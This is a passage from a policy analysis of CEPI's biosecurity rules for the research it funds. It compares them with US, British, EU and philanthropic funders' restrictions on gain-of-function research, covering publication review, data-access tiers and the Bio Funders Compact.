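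Prestige is also a poor guide to intent. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a US Army laboratory scientist, who would presumably have passed most credential checks. Strict entry checks therefore do not remove the need to monitor approved users.

Shutting people out would also cause practical problems. The PPX depends on data from many countries, and a country whose scientists cannot use the platform has less reason to contribute. The first researchers to see a new virus may work in a laboratory that has never applied for access. CEPI could reduce this second problem by verifying laboratories before an outbreak, much as it wants to settle safety rules in advance.

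CEPI plans to use the same access tiers to protect human genomes, clinical records, licensed software and trade secrets, so some refusals will have nothing to do with biosecurity. Sharing the tiers avoids running several access systems, but a rejected applicant might not know whether CEPI doubts their trustworthiness or lacks permission to share a company's data. CEPI is still developing the platform's governance, so it has not settled who would explain a refusal or hear an appeal.

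### Publishing results

CEPI has long treated openness as part of fair access. Its review of equitable access in its COVID-19 vaccine agreements (CEPI, 2022) has a dedicated section on open access, data, results and publications. In its comments on the draft pandemic agreement, CEPI asked governments to restore a provision on conditions for publicly funded research, such as the rapid sharing of data and samples. Those conditions help other laboratories respond to an outbreak and stop a company from keeping publicly funded results to itself.

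The Biosecurity Policy requires awardees to protect sensitive data, but the policy, the self-assessment form and the AI form do not include a review before publication. The nearest equivalent is the question about open-source release, which applies only to AI tools. An individual funding contract could contain a publication clause, although such clauses usually exist to protect patents and confidential information. An awardee with a worrying result therefore has a general duty to protect it but no set procedure for deciding whether to publish.

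Journals catch some of these cases. In another National Academies account, the virologist Michael Imperiale said that sensitive papers submitted to the American Society for Microbiology's journals may get extra reviews, and that the society had asked for changes to manuscripts but had never rejected one on biosafety or biosecurity grounds. He thought decisions about dissemination should come much earlier in the research. By the time a paper reaches a journal, its authors may have shared the results with colleagues or posted them online. An AI developer can avoid journals by putting a model straight into a public repository.

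A funder is well placed to act earlier, and the Bio Funders Compact suggests that funders review publications. RAND has published a procedure that shows what this could involve. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, propose assessments at three points:

1. Before submitting a proposal, the lead researcher fills in a short form on likely information hazards and on the benefits of the work. This usually takes less than 30 minutes.
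2. Within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the project's midpoint, the team answers 16 more detailed questions. This takes about an hour.
3. At the end, before publication, the team repeats both forms to catch anything unexpected.

The team scores likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5 each, and a matrix combines the two scores into a risk group. At low risk, the researchers can publish everything. At intermediate risk, they leave out hazardous details. At high risk, they share the results only with people who need them, and at critical risk they do not do the research.

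Suppose a study produces a finding that would help vaccine developers but could be misused by others. The team scores the likelihood at 3, or roughly even odds, and the consequence at 2. The finding is therefore at intermediate risk on the matrix, so the team continues the work and publishes the results without the methods or the sensitive datasets.

This outcome would conflict with a CEPI awardee's duty to share, since other scientists could not repeat the study from the paper alone. The awardee could reduce the conflict by giving vetted researchers managed access to the missing material. The dispute over trusted users would then affect ordinary publications as well as the PPX.

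Atanda and colleagues warn that a matrix can give probabilities of 0.01% and 1% the same score, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. This matters most for rare catastrophes, the main concern with pandemic viruses, and for these cases they recommend direct calculation and special care.

CEPI would have to adapt the procedure. RAND designed it for its own research, and Atanda and colleagues say laboratory work would need a modified version. RAND's managers also make the final decision, and a panel of internal and external experts advises them in difficult cases. CEPI would have to settle whether the awardee, CEPI staff or an outside panel decides, and what happens if they disagree.

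It would also need a faster version for emergencies. The midpoint of a 100-day vaccine project is day 50, so the second assessment would be due before the eight weeks were up. By then the team might already have shared sequences and early results with laboratories around the world.

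## How the policy compares with other funders' rules and what outside experts say

Five months after CEPI published its ban on enhanced viruses, the United States adopted a much broader one. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal money for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. It replaced the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), which had taken effect only in May 2025. CEPI cites guidance to the 2024 policy. That guidance may still help a reader understand the terms, but following it no longer shows compliance with US requirements.

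The US process also starts with researchers, who state in writing before applying whether their project meets the DGOF definition or could do so. If it might, a committee of at least five people at their institution helps them prepare a risk-benefit analysis. If an agency then wants to fund the project, a single independent body reviews a fuller assessment and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The researcher has to show how the experiments will avoid becoming DGOF research, and a plan to do such research safely is not enough.

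| Point | CEPI | US government |
|---|---|---|
| What it will not fund | Work expected to make a virus more dangerous to people than the wild type | DGOF research on any biological agent, and life-science research involving countries or entities of concern |
| Who reviews | CEPI staff, with outside experts for some proposals | The institution's committee, the funding agency and, for potential DGOF research, the independent body |
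| When | Before the award, and when the awardee reports a change | Before the application, before the award and at least once a year afterwards |
| Publications | No set review | The risk plan can require notice to journals before submission |
| Public reporting | No regular report announced | Annual report on the independent body's recommendations |
| Penalty | Up to loss of CEPI funding | Loss of federal funding and up to five years' ineligibility |

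The independent body may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work raised no concern. CEPI would benefit from a similar check, since a reviewer has little reason to look for a risk that the awardee overlooked on the self-assessment form.

### The US list of seven outcomes

Under the US policy, research counts as DGOF if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, and if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

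- more harmful effects from the agent, including the creation of mirror organisms, which are built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules;
- disruption of immunity or of a vaccine's effectiveness;
- resistance to treatments or preventive measures, or evasion of detection;
- greater stability, transmissibility or capacity to spread;
- a change in the species or tissues the agent can infect;
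- greater susceptibility in a human, animal or plant population;
- the creation or reconstruction of an eradicated or extinct agent.

CEPI's eight-item list overlaps with the US list, including on host range and vaccine evasion. The lists' different lengths matter less than the conditions attached to them, because the US list combines several properties in single entries. Unlike CEPI's ban, the US ban also covers bacteria, fungi and toxins, counts harm to animals, plants and the economy, and involves no comparison with the wild type.

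A project could therefore pass CEPI's test and fail the American one. Making a virus more harmful to cattle is one example, and rebuilding an extinct influenza virus may be another. An exact copy poses no more risk than the natural virus did, so on a literal reading it does not have enhanced epidemic or pandemic potential, even if hardly anyone alive is immune to it. CEPI would presumably refuse to fund such work, but it would be better if the definition clearly ruled it out.

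The US policy is also more specific on two points that CEPI leaves open. It includes an example of a significant consequence, a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Under the policy, research has the "potential" to cause an outcome only if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. CEPI could adopt similar wording for "significant societal harm" and "reasonably be anticipated" without widening its ban.

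The American text is also ambiguous. A footnote contains an instruction to weigh the benefit of research that contributes to medical countermeasures against its possible harm. If that weighing helps decide whether research counts as DGOF, the ban is partly a risk-benefit test, and reviewers could disagree about it much as they could under CEPI's policy.

### Laboratories that take both federal and CEPI money

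The US policy applies to these laboratories, but its funding ban does not cover work funded only by CEPI. An institution that receives federal life-science money must check all its life-science research against the US definitions, whoever funds it. Each year, it must report any potential or actual DGOF research with non-federal funding to its main federal life-science funder. In a law firm's summary, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, Baer (2026) also reads the policy as requiring institutions to monitor some research without federal funding.

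If a US university uses a CEPI grant to adapt a virus to laboratory animals and its committee decides that the work is potential DGOF research, the university must report the project but does not need the independent body's approval. If a federal agency also funds part of the project, the full review applies. An institution that fails to meet its reporting obligations risks losing its federal funding, so a reporting mistake on a CEPI project could cost it far more than the grant.

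A US federal agency must also assess the risk and the institution's ability to manage it before funding potentially threatening research in a country with inadequate oversight. Few countries oversee dual-use research, so many of CEPI's partners outside the United States could find federal money harder to obtain. A laboratory that has put CEPI's requirements into practice would have some evidence that it can manage the risk, but the agency would still apply US standards.

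The two funders also differ on synthetic DNA. By 13 July 2027, recipients of funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) must buy it from suppliers that meet a new national screening policy. By 11 October 2027, they must also buy benchtop synthesis machines from such suppliers. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, adds that NIH has set record-keeping requirements for these purchases. CEPI's rule already applies to new awardees, but its form requires only a signature. A laboratory funded by both could use its NIH records to support its signed statement to CEPI.

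### Do broad definitions deter useful research?

Critics of the US policy object mainly to its breadth. The American Society for Microbiology argued that shutting down several broadly defined categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather invest in safe facilities and training than prohibit the work. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, said in Huxiu's Chinese news report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research.

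Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long called for stricter controls, thinks agencies could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Vague wording can deter cautious researchers and let determined ones argue that a dangerous experiment is allowed.

Some evidence supports the worry about useful research. In 2025 the government paused 40 projects as possible DGOF research, and Huxiu reports that about half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. But these pauses followed a May 2025 executive order that several experts had already called vague and overly broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The pauses are evidence of what agencies may do when the wording is loose, and it is not yet clear how agencies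 will apply the more detailed definitions of 2026.

ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the US health department's preparedness office, responds to these concerns. It says the policy replaces several complex and subjective standards with a single clear one, is not intended to impede basic or applied research, and does not prohibit essential medical countermeasures. The definitions do give researchers some guidance, and the independent body could clear harmless projects. But a university that could lose five years of federal funding may avoid borderline work even if the government did not intend that.

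Much depends on instructions that the agencies have been slow to publish. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the flagged projects stay paused until NIH has set its own requirements. Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to publish guidance. Harvard Medical School was still telling institutions to watch for it in a list with entries up to 16 November.

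All these comments concern federal policy, not CEPI. The objection about breadth applies less to CEPI's written rule, which compares modified viruses with the wild type and covers only viruses, so a tuberculosis project would fall outside it. The financial threat is also smaller, because CEPI can withdraw only its own money. The objection about vagueness applies more, since CEPI has not explained how much harm is "significant" and rejects gain-of-function research without qualification in its FAQ. An applicant who reads only the FAQ might drop a harmless adaptation study that the policy would allow. There is no evidence yet on whether this has happened.

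CEPI can make only part of the American reply. It can fairly point out that its ban is narrow and that it has little reason to obstruct vaccine research, since it exists to fund vaccines. But it has not described an independent body to which an applicant could take a doubtful case.

### British, European and philanthropic funders

British funders use a broader definition than CEPI, but mainly to decide which projects need attention. The *Statement on research with potential misuse risk* from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British government's research funder, applies to biological and biomedical research that is meant to be beneficial but could be used for harm, cause harm through accidental release or attract someone with malicious intent. UKRI's councils for medicine (MRC) and biology (BBSRC) revised the statement together. According to UKRI's *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of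 research misuse*, application forms have included a question about misuse since early 2026, and the councils can ask for further assurances before they pay.

A broad definition does less damage when the funder responds with a question rather than a refusal. But UKRI can take this approach partly because other British bodies also supervise the work. UKRI's *Biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk* describes its approach as one part of a "multilayered oversight system". Many of the countries where CEPI works have few other layers of oversight, which is a good reason for CEPI to have at least one firm prohibition.

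The British research councils BBSRC and MRC and the large health charity Wellcome acknowledged in their *MRC BBSRC and WT statement on managing risks of research misuse* (2015) that their processes would not be enough to stop somebody who intended harm and would not identify new risks that arose during the research. CEPI's self-assessment has the same limits, so its audits and its awardees' duty to report changes are important.

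Wellcome's *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* now covers all the research it funds, including gain-of-function studies, mirror life and risky uses of AI. It also covers the dual-use implications of findings and publications, for which CEPI has no set procedure. Wellcome's enforcement is similar to CEPI's. Wellcome can include its policies in an audit of an organisation and impose sanctions for breaches, according to its *Responsible conduct of research*.

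Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, deals with misuse through ethics review. Applicants assess whether others could misuse their results, and independent experts can examine doubtful proposals before the European Commission signs a grant. The programme's regulation excludes a few kinds of research outright, such as human reproductive cloning, but its exclusions do not mention enhanced pathogens, so CEPI's ban is stricter in this respect. It is unclear whether the Gates Foundation has a public rule on the subject.

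### The Bio Funders Compact

CEPI and NTI launched the Bio Funders Compact in 2024 to persuade other funders to review their grants for biosafety and biosecurity. NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact* lists five commitments that signatories make. CEPI has clearly met two and has at least started on the others.

| Commitment | What CEPI has done |
|---|---|
| Review biosafety and biosecurity before funding | Introduced forms and staff review, though some 2026 calls have no biosecurity criterion |
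| Assess researchers' adherence after funding | Reserved the right to audit; no completed audit is known |
| Develop an implementation plan | Published one in April 2025 |
| Put a person or team in charge | Has had a biosecurity team since August 2023 |
| Share good practice with other funders | Published its forms and helped with NTI's guidance |

The second commitment is the hardest for outsiders to judge. In the compact, NTI suggests laboratory inspections, periodic reviews of research plans and audits of written procedures. These are only examples, so CEPI need not do all of them, but to meet the commitment it has to carry out assessments rather than just have the right to audit.

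Another suggestion is that funders share records of research they declined to fund. CEPI could do this without identifying applicants, for instance by describing the type of experiment and the reason for refusal. This would help other funders and give applicants the worked examples the policy lacks.

In August 2026, two years after the launch, NTI still listed only the three founding signatories: CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio. Wellcome and the Gates Foundation were not on the list. Larger funders had attended the compact's Bio Funders Forum, which met for the second time in May 2025. Signatories have to find staff and money for reviews, which may partly explain why these funders attended but did not sign. The compact's ability to change how large funders behave remains unproven.

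### NTI's guidance for funders

The compact leaves each funder to design its own reviews. In January 2026, NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* filled in much of the detail, with three steps for proposals that have already passed scientific review.

Under NTI's guidance, a funder first does a quick screen to check whether a project involves a pathogen with known epidemic or pandemic risk, a modification that could enable large-scale harm, or an agent whose risk is unknown. Any one of these requires a detailed assessment. Much of CEPI's laboratory work would need one, because CEPI chooses its viruses for their epidemic potential. An animal study with unmodified Ebola virus, for example, would need a detailed assessment even though CEPI's ban does not cover it.

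In the second step, the funder estimates the size and likelihood of the harm and compares the project with safer ways to spend the money. A project with potential for widespread human harm should go ahead only if the applicant and funder can show that:

- the research would be safe, secure and responsible;
- they have minimised the remaining risk;
- it should bring substantial public health benefits in the near term, with a plausible plan to share them fairly around the world;
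- no safer research could achieve the same public health ends.

CEPI's long-standing work on equitable access should help with the third requirement. The "near term" condition is harder to meet for a vaccine against a threat that has not yet appeared, since its main benefit may come decades later or never. The fourth requirement is stricter than CEPI's stated test, which is that the benefits should outweigh the risks. A project could pass that test even if a safer experiment would answer the same question. CEPI could add a line to its form asking which alternatives the applicant considered and why they would not work.

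The third step deals with protective measures. The funder confirms that the facility meets recognised standards, checks whether a qualified biosafety officer has approved the proposal, and considers paying for improvements if resources are inadequate. CEPI already lets awardees request money for improvements. NTI also wants each project to have a publication plan for sensitive results, and a plan to pause and notify the funder if something dangerous and unexpected turns up. CEPI's forms require the awardee to report changes but do not explicitly require either plan.

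CEPI is ahead of NTI's guidance on AI. The guidance excludes AI-enabled biological design, which NTI promised to cover in a separate framework, while CEPI already has a risk form for such projects, though the form's scoring has weaknesses. The guidance is not a fully independent standard for judging CEPI, because CEPI's Director of Biosecurity, Andrew Hebbeler, contributed to it. Lipsitch also contributed.

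### What outsiders have said about CEPI itself

The outsiders who know CEPI's biosecurity work best have ties to the organization. NTI chose CEPI as its partner for the compact, which implies that it trusts CEPI's intentions, but NTI also needs the compact to succeed and once employed Hebbeler. Sentinel Bio and RAND are working with CEPI on its AI platform. Canada's government paid for the biosecurity strategy and had an official on the Strategy Group.

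That group was the closest thing to outside scrutiny while CEPI was writing its strategy. Its members had the standing to challenge weak ideas in private, but CEPI appointed them as advisers, and the strategy they worked on came out more than a year before the policy. Their involvement is evidence that CEPI sought expert advice, not an independent judgement of the policy, let alone of how CEPI applies it.

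It is unclear whether an independent evaluator, donor or parliament has reviewed the policy, or whether any named critic has argued that a vaccine funder should not police its own grants. The policy was ten months old in December 2026, so a full evaluation would be early. Donors could already ask how many projects CEPI has assessed, how many it has changed or refused, and whether anyone outside CEPI has checked a sample of the decisions.

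Self-policing is a concern even without a named critic, because CEPI's interest in successful projects could sway a close decision without anyone acting in bad faith. The US government has dealt with a similar conflict by sending doubtful projects to a body outside the agency that wants to fund them, although federal agencies set up that body and officials sit on it.

CEPI could not simply copy this arrangement. A 90-day review would use up nearly all of a 100-day vaccine project, and even the 30 days that the US policy allows for urgent cases would take almost a third of it. CEPI's staff also know the projects and can suggest a safer design early, when changes are easier to make. A small outside panel could avoid most of the delay by ruling on common types of experiment before an outbreak and leaving only new or borderline cases for urgent review. This would have a precedent at CEPI, which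 already sends some animal research to an outside centre for advice.
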